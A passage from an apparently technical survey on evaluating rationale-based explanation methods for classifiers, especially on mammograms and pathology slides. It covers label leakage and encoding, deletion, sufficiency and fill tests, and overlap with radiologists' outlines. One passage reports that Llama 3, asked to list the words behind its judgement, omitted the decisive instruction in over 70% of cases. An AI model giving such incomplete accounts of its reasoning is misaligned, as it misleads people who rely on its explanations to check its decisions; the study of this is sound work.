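They tested this on artificial data with 11 random numbers per case. The sign of the eleventh number determined which of two formulas produced the label, so this number mattered in every case. REAL-X always selected it. Across three versions of the data, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and BASE-X in 25% to 35%.

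Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, explain why a model might drop such a feature about half the time. These methods replace a dropped number with zero. If the selector drops the eleventh number only when it is positive, the predictor can treat zero as a code for "positive" and loses nothing. They proved that a model can omit such a feature at least as often as its more common case occurs, which here means 50% of the time. In their runs, INVASE selected the number in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of all the relevant features. This rose to at least 99.8% when Ellinson and colleagues corrected its errors on the eleventh number by hand, so that number accounted for nearly all of its omissions.

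Random masks do not always prevent the problem. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) gave REAL-X images made of four patches, with two colours on the left and two animals on the right. The label was the top right animal if the upper left patch was blue, and the bottom right animal if it was red. REAL-X had to select a single patch, and for every image in the dataset it chose the patch with the animal that the colour indicated.

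If colours and animals are independent and equally common, a predictor that receives only a dog at the top right should give "dog" a probability of 75%, because this patch determines the label half the time and the label is "dog" in half of the other cases. A colour alone gives 50%, so the animal is the better choice even for a predictor that knows no code. But the selector has already checked the colour, so the animal it shows always matches the label. Someone looking at the rationale would see a dog and the label "dog", which looks like a perfect explanation, and would have no reason to suspect that the colour mattered.

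The limit of one patch is part of the cause, since the colour and the animal together would have been a complete rationale. In the tests by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X could keep as many features as it needed, and it always included the deciding one. A tight limit on area can therefore leave relevant evidence out of the rationale, even when the predictor has learned from random masks.

### What counts as leakage?

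Puli and colleagues call the general phenomenon *encoding* and define it by comparing two probabilities. Let v be the set of kept features, a their values, and y the label. The selection encodes the label if

P(y | x_v = a, the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

for some selections that occur in practice. In the animal task, the probability of "dog" is 75% given the patch alone and 100% given that the selector chose it. The definition covers both a meaningless patch whose position signals the label and a meaningful patch that leaves out the reason for its selection.

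They then compared three ways of scoring selections on the animal task. ROAR, in their version, removes the selected patches and trains a new network on the rest, so a high score means little information remains. The EVAL-X score is the average log probability of the correct label, and −0.69 corresponds to guessing. STRIPE-X, their own method, is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for encoding. Higher scores are better in every column.

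| Selected patches | Encodes the label? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR rates the incomplete rationale as highly as the complete one, because once the relevant animal is removed, the remaining patches carry no information about the label. EVAL-X ranks the complete rationale first, but it ranks the incomplete one above a fixed patch, whose selection reveals nothing about the label. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding selections above both encoding ones. However, it needs another network to estimate how much the selection reveals, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such estimates can distort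 the scores.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that, to avoid leakage altogether, the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the features it includes. On a small problem with ten binary inputs, they computed the best accuracy possible without leakage for a given number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded it, so all three must have leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two inputs, although the label depended on all ten.

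Their alternative, SUWR, uncovers the input in steps and bases each choice only on what it has already uncovered, so it makes its first choice without seeing any of the input. It still worked surprisingly well on small pictures of clothing, where it was more accurate with six patches of 3 × 3 pixels than a method that used the same ten patches for every picture. But clothes fill most of those pictures. If a tumour lay in one of 77 patches and the others gave no hint of its location, SUWR would have to uncover 39 patches on average to find it.

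The strict condition seems too demanding for mammograms. A selector that searches the whole breast and shows the most suspicious patch does what a radiologist would want, but it violates the condition because its choice implies that the other patches looked less suspicious. For a prediction of cancer, a more useful test is whether the patch itself justifies the prediction. A prediction of "healthy" from a few patches always depends on trusting that the selector would have shown a tumour if there had been one.

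Hide&Seek instead tries to conceal the mask by filling dropped features with random values from the data. The predictor then cannot easily distinguish real features from replaced ones, and the two networks can still train together. In theory, leakage is impossible if the mask is all-or-nothing and the random values fit the kept ones. In practice, Hide&Seek blends real and random values and draws each random value independently. This still worked on the artificial data, where it selected the deciding number in more than 99% of cases even when the features were strongly correlated.

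Images are likely to be harder, because independently drawn pixels look like static next to real tissue and could reveal the outline of the kept region. Ellinson and colleagues' only image test used handwritten threes and eights. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish the two digits, but the comparison was made by eye, and the selected regions were not scored.

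### Is text any safer?

Text leaves as much room for a code as images do. The choice of one word from an average beer review can carry 7.2 bits, slightly more than the choice of one patch from 77. But a person can notice the code more easily in text. If a model calls a review negative and shows a single hyphen as its rationale, any reader can see that something is wrong. If the rationale is a patch of ordinary breast tissue, even a radiologist who sees nothing in it cannot be sure whether it is meaningless or contains a faint pattern that the network has learned to recognize.

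Readers lose this advantage when the selected words make sense but an important word is missing. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and select every word it had based its answer on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film, which looks reasonable on its own, but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied.

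*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a similar risk with saliency maps. Common methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM compute a map for one chosen class and can leave out evidence against it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain". Without the word "denies", a 55% chance of readmission might appear to be 80%. A doctor who sees "chest pain" highlighted can check the rest of the sentence in a second or two, but checking what a selector has left out of a mammogram means examining the whole mammogram.

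## Testing whether the prediction rests on the selected region

An experiment can partly replace such an examination. The experimenter changes the image, runs the model again and compares the predictions. If a prediction depends on a region, removing the rest of the image should leave the prediction unchanged, while removing the region should change it.

### Keeping a region and removing it

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores for saliency maps. The *deletion* test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The *insertion* test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image. Each score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed or added. In the deletion test, if the probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 while the first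 10% of the pixels are removed and then stays there, the area is 0.14. If it falls only when the last 10% are removed, the area is 0.86. Low scores are therefore good for deletion and high scores for insertion.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human annotations, because comparing a map with an object's outline penalizes the map for marking background that the model uses.

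A rationale is a single region instead of a ranking, so it needs only one step of each test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, a study of text classifiers, express the results as differences:

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(selected part alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the selected part)

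Here p is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. Suppose the model predicts cancer, and p is 0.90 for the whole mammogram, 0.85 for the selected region alone and 0.40 for the rest of the image. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and lower is better. The comprehensiveness score, which corresponds to exclusion, is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and higher is better. If p were still 0.88 for the rest of the image, the region would be sufficient, but the model would not need it.

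A true rationale model partly guarantees that the prediction rests on the selected region, because the predictor receives only that region and the mask. One can still test whether the region is enough for a predictor that hasn't learned any code the selector may use to signal the label, as EVAL-X does, and whether the rest of the image supports the same prediction. Both tests are informative for saliency maps and for models such as GMIC that also use features of the whole image.

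### Something has to fill the gap

A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing it, and the replacement can itself affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" regardless of what the region shows. On a mammogram, a black square in the middle of the breast resembles no real tissue, so if the predicted probability of cancer changes, the cause may be the square rather than the loss of the tissue it covers.

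Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each test. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image, which avoids sharp edges. Their deletion test uses constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings. They also chose these fills partly because blurring raised the insertion scores of all methods and because they wanted deletion to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. The latter aim is questionable, since a fill can fool a classifier simply by looking strange.

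A fill can also hide too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels and found that filling each one with its own average colour hid less from the model than using one colour for all. The problem grew with the number of superpixels, because small superpixels are already almost uniform and averaging them leaves a coarse copy of the image, much as the even pixel mask does.

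*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for the first few steps, while insertion starts from solid black. This makes sense for saliency maps, but the main claim for a rationale is that it is sufficient, and testing sufficiency requires hiding most of the image.

Adding more of the original image does not always strengthen a prediction either. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels from which a standard network recognized a ladybug. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the network's prediction changed to newt. In another photograph, the pixels that sufficed for "wash basin" gave that class a probability of only 4%, compared with 60% for the whole image. "Wash basin" was still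 the most likely class, which is all their basic definition of sufficiency requires. A claim that a region is sufficient therefore means little unless it also gives the probability the network assigns to the class from that region.

### Deleted words and training on fragments

Text has the same problem in a milder form. A word can be deleted without leaving a gap, and the sentence may still be grammatical, whereas removing a patch from a mammogram leaves a hole in the image. But a text with most of its words missing is also unlike ordinary training data.

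Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with a placeholder, setting their numerical representations to zero, hiding them from the model's attention, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes from another language model. They removed the same random words each time, yet the model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 10 points between methods. Plausible substitutes were often among the worst. The paper doesn't explain why, but when most of a review is missing, the substitutes may well add opinions that the review didn't contain.

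Their main objection to unfamiliar input is that a model's response to it depends largely on the random weights the model started with. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and we test it by replacing the word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. A second model, trained on the same data from different starting weights, might respond differently to the placeholder. The importance score would then reflect the starting weights as well as what the model learned from the data.

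As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text that kept only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also removed most of the difference between the ways of deleting words. The explanations then scored worse in many cases, and comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points for one search method. Some of the good scores for ordinary models evidently came from the models' erratic response to incomplete text.

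The choice of fill therefore matters much less when the predictor has trained on masked images. P2P trains its predictor on images with blacked-out regions, so the network treats black as a sign that the selector removed something. But this holds only for the kinds of mask that occurred in training. A predictor trained together with its selector adapts to the regions the selector prefers. An exclusion test removes exactly those regions, so the predictor's output may again be unreliable. Training on random masks, as REAL-X does, prepares the predictor better for both tests.

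### When random order does as well as a saliency map

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill matters for a medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained the classifier on 792 scans and tested seven saliency methods on 116 others.

The classifier is a *transformer*, a network that divides an image into patches and computes each patch's features partly from a weighted mixture of the others. The weights are called attention. Setting the attention to a patch to zero removes the patch from the computation, so its pixels don't need to be replaced. Poolpol and colleagues compared this with replacing the pixels with one of three values: a black or a white far outside the range of real scans, or the lowest intensity in each scan. They removed patches in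 steps of 5%, starting with the most important.

The table gives deletion scores for random order and four of the methods. Lower scores are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Removed from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
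| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Removing patches from the attention shows a large difference between random order, which scores 0.512, and Grad-CAM, which scores 0.336. With black patches, the scores are 0.355 and 0.347 and their confidence intervals overlap, so that column alone would suggest that Grad-CAM barely identifies which patches matter.

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the two columns. The score for random order accounts for the difference, because black patches lower the model's confidence even where the covered tissue matters little. All the scores with black patches are close to one third, roughly the average expected if the model gave every scan the same output. The black patches seem to disrupt the model so quickly that the order of removal makes no difference. The poor result is therefore due to the test rather than the maps. Filling patches with the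 lowest intensity in the scan, which is at least a realistic value, separates Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention does.

The comparison between methods also depends on whether each map is specific to one class. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while some attention methods make one map for the whole scan. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, most of the way to the score for random order.

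The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to better models. Removing patches from the attention is possible only in transformers, and a scan with half its patches missing is still unusual input for a model trained on complete scans. But removing patches doesn't add false content, and the effect of black patches in this test was large enough to give reason to distrust similar tests that filled patches only with black.

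### ROAD and the shape of the mask

For other networks, the gap needs a less conspicuous fill. ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

x = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

If the direct neighbours have brightness 100, 100, 110 and 110 and the diagonal ones 90, 100, 110 and 120, the missing pixel becomes 70 + 35 = 105. In a larger gap, some neighbours are missing too, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognize the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

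Hiding the shape of the mask matters because the shape alone can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues made masks from saliency maps for CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It classified up to almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The masks can reveal the class even if no selector has learned to encode it, because a good saliency map of a ship may have the shape of a ship.

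The position of a removed region can reveal the answer, which can distort the results of tests such as ROAR that train a new network on the images after removal. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a saliency map correctly marks the object. The test blacks out the object, but the new network can still find the answer from the position of the black area. Its accuracy stays high, so the marked region wrongly appears unimportant.

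Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero when they filled the removed pixels with a constant, and about 0.6 when they used ROAD's fill. With ROAD's fill, the rankings were also nearly the same whether or not they trained a new network, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping this training cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

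However, agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing saliency maps, which adds no information about the model, improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons, so the scores must still depend partly on the geometry of the mask. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD also has no direct counterpart for text because it relies on properties of images. One can estimate a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, but not a missing word.

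ROAD seems less suitable for image rationales than for scattered pixels. If a 256-pixel patch is missing from a mammogram, ROAD fills it by averaging inwards from the border. The filled area is smooth, with faint noise and none of the texture of breast tissue, so a network could easily detect it.

### Filling the gap with invented tissue

A generative model can supply the missing texture. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020), Major, Lenis and colleagues trained one on healthy mammograms to fill holes from the surrounding tissue. A classifier that detects masses had an AUC of 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 when the model refilled random holes in healthy breasts, and 0.83 when it refilled holes in masses. A similar test in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) gave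 AUCs of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.86.

The refilled healthy tissue serves as a control, showing that the invented tissue has little effect by itself, so the larger drop for masses probably comes from what was removed. The MRI study used the same kind of control, blacking out patches in random order, but that control failed.

Generated tissue becomes less convincing as the replaced area grows. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to replace lesions with healthy tissue. Six radiologists rated 100 of the edited mammograms, and those with larger replaced areas tended to get lower ratings. For photographs, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limits the filled area to half the image, because the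 generator often adds a new object of another class when the area is larger.

These fills are better suited to testing exclusion than sufficiency, because removing GMIC's six patches requires filling in at most 7% of a mammogram, while keeping only those patches would require filling in at least 93%.

A good fill is also hard to define. *IBO* (2024), which fills gaps in pathology images, evaluates fills by their visual similarity to the original tissue. By that measure, a fill that perfectly restored the tumour would score highest, even though the purpose was to remove the tumour.

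Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generative fills in principle, because a fill uses one opaque model to explain another. A change in the prediction may then come from the classifier or the generator. Kelly and colleagues also note that masking reveals little about negative results, since a scan without a tumour has no tumour to remove. Their method changes pixels in a small area of such a scan until the classifier predicts disease.

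### FOCI: testing classifiers that already exist

Jung and colleagues designed FOCI to find out whether a few tiles are enough for an existing pathology classifier. The classifier stays frozen, and only a selector with about 130,000 adjustable numbers trains. For each slide, the selector keeps the 32 tiles with the highest scores. The classifier then processes the kept and the dropped tiles separately, and the selector learns from the loss

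loss = −0.5 · log(p_keep) + max(0.9 − p_keep, 0) + 0.5 · max(p_drop − 0.2, 0) + small terms

where p_keep and p_drop are the probabilities of the true class. As in ReaMIL's loss, the terms with p_keep encourage sufficiency and the term with p_drop encourages exclusion. If the kept tiles give the true class 0.7 and the dropped tiles give it 0.6, these terms add 0.18, 0.20 and 0.20. The small terms favour tiles that lie close together and keep the scores stable.

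Jung and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 1,043 lung slides, 1,126 breast slides and 10,615 prostate slides. The lung and breast tasks were the same as ReaMIL's, and the prostate task was to distinguish malignant from benign tissue. MSK is the number of tiles needed to reach 90% for the true class. The table gives the average MSK first with each classifier's own ranking of the tiles, usually by attention, and then with FOCI's ranking.

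| Classifier | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 7.3 → 3.2 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 16.5 → 10.6 |
| ACMIL | 6.1 → 1.8 | 3.4 → 2.3 | 4.8 → 3.1 |
| ABMIL | 2.7 → 1.5 | 1.1 → 3.2 | 4.1 → 5.4 |
| CLAM-SB | 2.1 → 1.6 | 1.2 → 4.2 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
| AttriMIL | 3.2 → 2.2 | 3.5 → 6.8 | 3.3 → 4.4 |
| ASMIL | 1.4 → 4.2 | 15.8 → 12.8 | 11.2 → 27.4 |
| MHIM-MIL | 2.8 → 3.6 | 12.2 → 14.9 | 5.3 → 6.3 |

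FOCI reduced the number of tiles needed in 11 of the 21 cases. It helped TransMIL and ACMIL on all three datasets. TransMIL doesn't rank tiles itself, so FOCI was compared with a substitute ranking computed from TransMIL's internal features. For breast cancer, ABMIL and CLAM-SB already needed little more than one tile, which left no room for improvement, and FOCI's ranking made the result worse. FOCI's ranking also mostly did worse than those of ASMIL and MHIM-MIL, which already concentrate on selected tiles during training.

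These averages leave out slides on which the true class did not reach 90% within 256 tiles. Between 58% and 97% of slides reached this threshold. When Jung and colleagues removed the −log(p_keep) term from FOCI's loss, the share of lung slides that reached it with TransMIL fell from 90% to 34%. The average MSK also fell, from 3.2 to 1.5, but this does not by itself show an improvement because the average covers fewer slides.

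### Thirty-two random tiles

As a control, Jung and colleagues gave TransMIL 32 random tiles from each slide and compared its AUC with the AUC for FOCI's 32 tiles. They also trained a version of FOCI that adapts the number of tiles to the slide, using about 30 on average.

| Tiles that TransMIL receives | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slide | 0.974 | 0.907 | 0.989 |
| 32 random tiles | 0.969 | 0.881 | 0.931 |
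| FOCI's 32 tiles | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.945 |
| FOCI, adaptive number | 0.963 | 0.907 | 0.934 |

On lung slides, FOCI's tiles give an AUC of 0.954, which is only 0.020 below the whole slide but also below the 0.969 from random tiles. FOCI's result varied by about 0.017 between training runs, so it may not be worse than random selection, but there is no sign that it is better. The classifier can apparently recognize the type of lung cancer from almost any sample of the slide, so the small drop from the whole slide is not good evidence of sufficiency by itself.

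For slides with more than 1,024 tiles, Jung and colleagues first kept the 1,024 with the strongest features and drew the random tiles from these, so the "whole slide" was not always complete and the "random" selection was not entirely random. Random tiles from the complete slide might do worse. Even so, there are more than 10^60 ways to choose 32 tiles from 1,024, and since random choices did so well, a large share of them must be nearly sufficient.

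Removing tiles leads to the same conclusion. When Jung and colleagues deleted FOCI's 32 highest-ranked tiles from the lung slides, the probability of the correct cancer type fell by only 0.013 on average. Deleting 256 tiles lowered it by 0.046. FOCI's loss encourages exclusion, but no selector can achieve it with 32 tiles if the evidence is spread across the slide and the classifier can't change.

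On breast slides, FOCI's fixed selection beats random tiles by only 0.004, which is within the variation between runs. The adaptive version scores 0.907, matching the whole slide, and beats random selection by 0.026. This is the clearest case in which the choice of tiles matters. The adaptive version uses slightly fewer tiles on average, so the gain can't come from showing the classifier more tissue.

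On the prostate task, FOCI's fixed selection scores 0.014 better than random tiles but 0.044 worse than the whole slide. Jung and colleagues group prostate with lung as a case in which random tiles already preserve much of the prediction, leaving little room for a selector to improve on them. That seems doubtful for prostate, because random tiles score 0.058 worse than the whole slide. ABMIL, a different classifier, reached 0.989 with the 32 tiles it ranked highest. A small selection can therefore be sufficient for the prostate task, at least with ABMIL, and FOCI may not have found equally good selections for TransMIL.

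On mammograms, GMIC's patch prediction did far worse with random patches than with selected ones. The same level of sufficiency is therefore much stronger evidence for a selected region on a mammogram than for a set of tiles on a lung slide.

### Several regions can each be enough

Several regions of an image can each be sufficient for a prediction, so even a perfect sufficiency test doesn't identify a single basis for it. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches photographs for sets of superpixels that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original score when the rest of the image is blurred. Each set is minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would be enough. The search often finds several such sets for one photograph.

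Carter and colleagues saw the same thing when they searched CIFAR-10 images with two algorithms. One found pixels mostly along edges, and the other found different pixels. All the selections passed the same sufficiency test. The pixels a user would see as the explanation therefore depended on the search algorithm, even though the classifier and the image were the same.

Text experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that sufficient selections can be easy to find. The researchers tried up to about 1,000 random sets of words and kept the best. This random search beat LIME, a widely used explanation method, on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

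The number of sufficient regions depends on the image and the task. Kelly and colleagues used a tool that can find several explanations per image, but it found only one in each of their brain scans and skin photographs. An image with a single tumour or skin lesion may contain fewer sufficient regions than a lung slide full of cancer cells.

Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels *complete* if it is sufficient for the prediction, removing it changes the prediction, and no smaller part of it has both properties. Suppose a mammogram shows two tumours and either one is enough for the model to predict cancer. Neither tumour alone is complete, because removing it leaves the other, and the model still predicts cancer. A complete region has to include one tumour and enough of the other that the model no longer predicts cancer from the rest of the image.

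This makes the choice less arbitrary but the region larger. On the lung slides, deleting a quarter of the 1,024 tiles barely changed the prediction, so a complete selection might have to cover most of the slide. Such a selection would describe the classifier well but would hardly narrow down where a pathologist should look.

### Controls for a sound test

The most basic control is a set of random regions with the same total area as the selected one. They should have a similar shape and the same number of pieces, since six separate patches sample more parts of an image than one block of the same area. On a mammogram, they should lie within the breast, because much of the image is empty background and almost any selection of tissue would beat background patches. Several random draws are needed to see how much the results vary.

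The complement (everything outside the selected region) needs the same comparison. A drop in the probability of cancer from 0.90 to 0.60 after removing the region supports the selection only if removing random regions of equal area lowers it much less. By itself, a small drop could mean either that the model ignores the region or that the rest of the image contains the same evidence.

Finally, a test should use more than one fill, preferably with different weaknesses. Black leaves a sharp outline, averaging from the neighbours leaves an unnaturally smooth area, and a generative model may invent a finding. With transformers, one can also remove patches from the attention. Refilling healthy tissue, as Major and colleagues did, shows how much each fill changes the prediction by itself. If filling the selected region changes the prediction more than filling random regions does, and this holds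 for every fill, the fill is unlikely to be the reason. If the difference appears with only one fill, one should first check whether the others disrupt the model wherever they are placed, as the black patches did in the breast MRI study.

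## Comparing selected regions with radiologists' outlines

Removing or keeping regions tests only how the model responds. A region could pass these tests and still look absurd to a doctor, so researchers also compare highlighted regions with the outlines that radiologists draw around findings. The beer-review experiment compared the selected text with labelled sentences, which almost anyone who can read could have labelled. Outlines on medical images are a weaker standard because only specialists can draw them, specialists disagree about them, and many real findings have no outline.

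### What the outlines leave out

ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, has boxes around the findings on only 880 of them. As Qiu (2026) explains in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, a single radiologist drew each box, so there is no second reader's box to compare it with. The radiologist also already knew which finding to mark, because software had extracted its name from the written report.

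In the NYU mammogram data, radiologists outlined the biopsied lesions with the pathology reports at hand, but they could see no lesion on the mammograms in about 32.8% of the biopsied examinations. Ultrasound or MRI had revealed those lesions. These examinations still have a "benign" or "malignant" label from the biopsy, so they can count towards the AUC, but they cannot count towards a Dice score because they have no outline.

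A model may still detect something on such an image. Shen and colleagues show the mammogram of a 59-year-old woman with dense breasts. A radiologist had judged an asymmetry on it to be benign because it looked unchanged from earlier images. GMIC's map for malignant findings marked the site of a cancer, which an ultrasound scan that day showed as an irregular mass 1.2 cm across. One example can't show how often this happens, and without outlines it is hard to tell such successes from lucky guesses.

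Other findings are visible but have no outline because nobody biopsied them. On another breast, GMIC's map for benign findings marked three places. Only one had been biopsied and therefore outlined, but the radiologist's report described the other two as probably benign. An overlap score would count those two as errors.

Outlines on pathology slides have similar gaps. In BRACS, a public set of breast tissue slides, experts outlined representative regions instead of every lesion, as Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They studied classifiers that use attention to weight the tiles of a slide. In 60% to 73% of slides with atypical lesions, which are intermediate between benign tissue and cancer, none of the 16 tiles with the most attention lay in the outlined lesion. But the median lesion covered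 0.17% of the slide, and 16 random tiles would miss a lesion of that size about 97% of the time. Some of the high-attention tiles may also have shown lesions that no one had outlined.

### Points and overlaps

The simplest score is the *pointing game*, which counts a hit if the highest point of a heat map lies inside the outline and reports the share of cases with a hit, called the hit rate. Overlap scores compare whole regions. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover, and the *Dice score* is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. If two regions of 100 square millimetres each share 50, the IoU is 50/150 = 0.33 and the Dice score is 2 × 50/200 = 0.50.

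Hits and overlap can lead to opposite conclusions about the same image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) shows a saliency map for fluid around the lungs that had an IoU of only 0.078, although its highest point was a hit. On another X-ray, a radiologist's outline matched the reference outline fairly well, with an IoU of 0.682, but the point the radiologist chose as most representative lay outside the reference outline.

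Overlap scores are a poor measure of rationales, because a rationale should be small and may include only the most informative part of a lesion. On one mammogram, GMIC's map marked only part of a large cancer that a radiologist had outlined in full. Overlap scores penalize such partial selections, and they also penalize large selections, even those that contain the whole lesion. P2P's localization score, the share of the selected area inside the outline, does not penalize small selections, but Qiu notes that a model can raise such a score just by drawing smaller regions.

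The pointing game also has to be adapted, because a selection of several patches has no single highest point. Evaluators can test only the patch with the highest score, or count a hit if any patch touches the outline, though hits become easier with each additional patch.

### How closely experts agree

Saporta and colleagues also measured how well specialists did on the same tests as a model. Two radiologists drew reference outlines on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three others, who knew which findings were present, drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding. The resulting dataset is called CheXlocalize.

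Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Diagnosis* that radiologists' points lay inside the reference outline in 80.1% of cases, averaged over nine findings, compared with 59.9% for the highest points of Grad-CAM maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report a higher rate for radiologists, 88.8%, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They pooled 520 findings from the same dataset, so common findings counted for more. By either measure, radiologists pointed outside the reference outline in at least one case out of ten.

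Radiologists agree less on how far a finding extends. Qiu compared the two sets of outlines and found that, although both groups had the same instructions, the second group's were usually smaller, with a median area 68% of the reference. At that ratio, even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger one, the IoU would be only 0.68 and the Dice score 0.81. A model that reproduced one group's outline perfectly could score no higher against the other's.

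Experts agree much more closely on organs and tissue than on lesions. Radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92 in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*. Two radiologists' outlines of dense tissue on three-dimensional breast scans had a median Dice score of 0.84 in *A Workflow to Efficiently Generate Dense Tissue Ground Truth Masks* (2026). Two radiation oncologists' outlines of melanoma lesions on whole-body scans had a median of 0.63 in *GLOW-FDG* (2026).

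*TriALS* (2026) reports an average Dice score of 0.742 between two radiologists for liver lesions on scans with a contrast agent, and 0.574 without it. These averages come from only 16 cases and don't reflect a typical one, because the radiologists either drew almost the same outline or disagreed about whether a lesion was visible at all. None of these lesion studies used mammograms, but they suggest that GMIC's Dice score of 0.325 for cancers should be compared with roughly 0.6 or 0.7 rather than with 1.

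### What chance alone achieves

A hit rate means little unless we know how often a map with no information would score a hit. Gosai and colleagues divided each X-ray into 64 cells and asked language models to choose the cell that best represented a given finding. A choice was a hit if the reference outline covered at least half of the cell. If an outline covers at least half of eight cells, for example, a random choice is a hit 8/64 = 12.5% of the time. The average hit rate expected by chance was 11.9%. MedGemma, a medical model, achieved 17.7%, GPT-4 39.1% and GPT-5 49.7%. Newer models have replaced all three.

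Random choice is a weak baseline because some findings almost always appear in the same place. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 consistently chose cells near the centre of the image and was right in 89.1% of cases, while GPT-5 varied its choice more and was right in 72.0%. For fluid in the lungs, GPT-4 also kept choosing a central cell, which often lay over the heart, and GPT-5 did much better.

Qiu used a stricter control that takes typical positions into account. Qiu turned each heat map into a box, then moved the box a short distance, to a random position, or to the centre of the image, keeping its size the same. A box counted as correct if at least 10% of it lay inside the radiologist's box. Averaged over eight findings in ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM's boxes were correct in 54.7% of cases, and the best type of moved box for each finding was correct in 40.6%. A box of the same size in a plausible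 place could therefore get most of Grad-CAM's score.

Class activation mapping produces larger boxes, and with these a fixed box found an enlarged heart every time. The two methods reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the overlap score. Grad-CAM's average success rate on CheXlocalize was 59.8%, slightly below the moved boxes' 60.6%. Radiologists' outlines beat moved copies of themselves on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, so the test can be passed.

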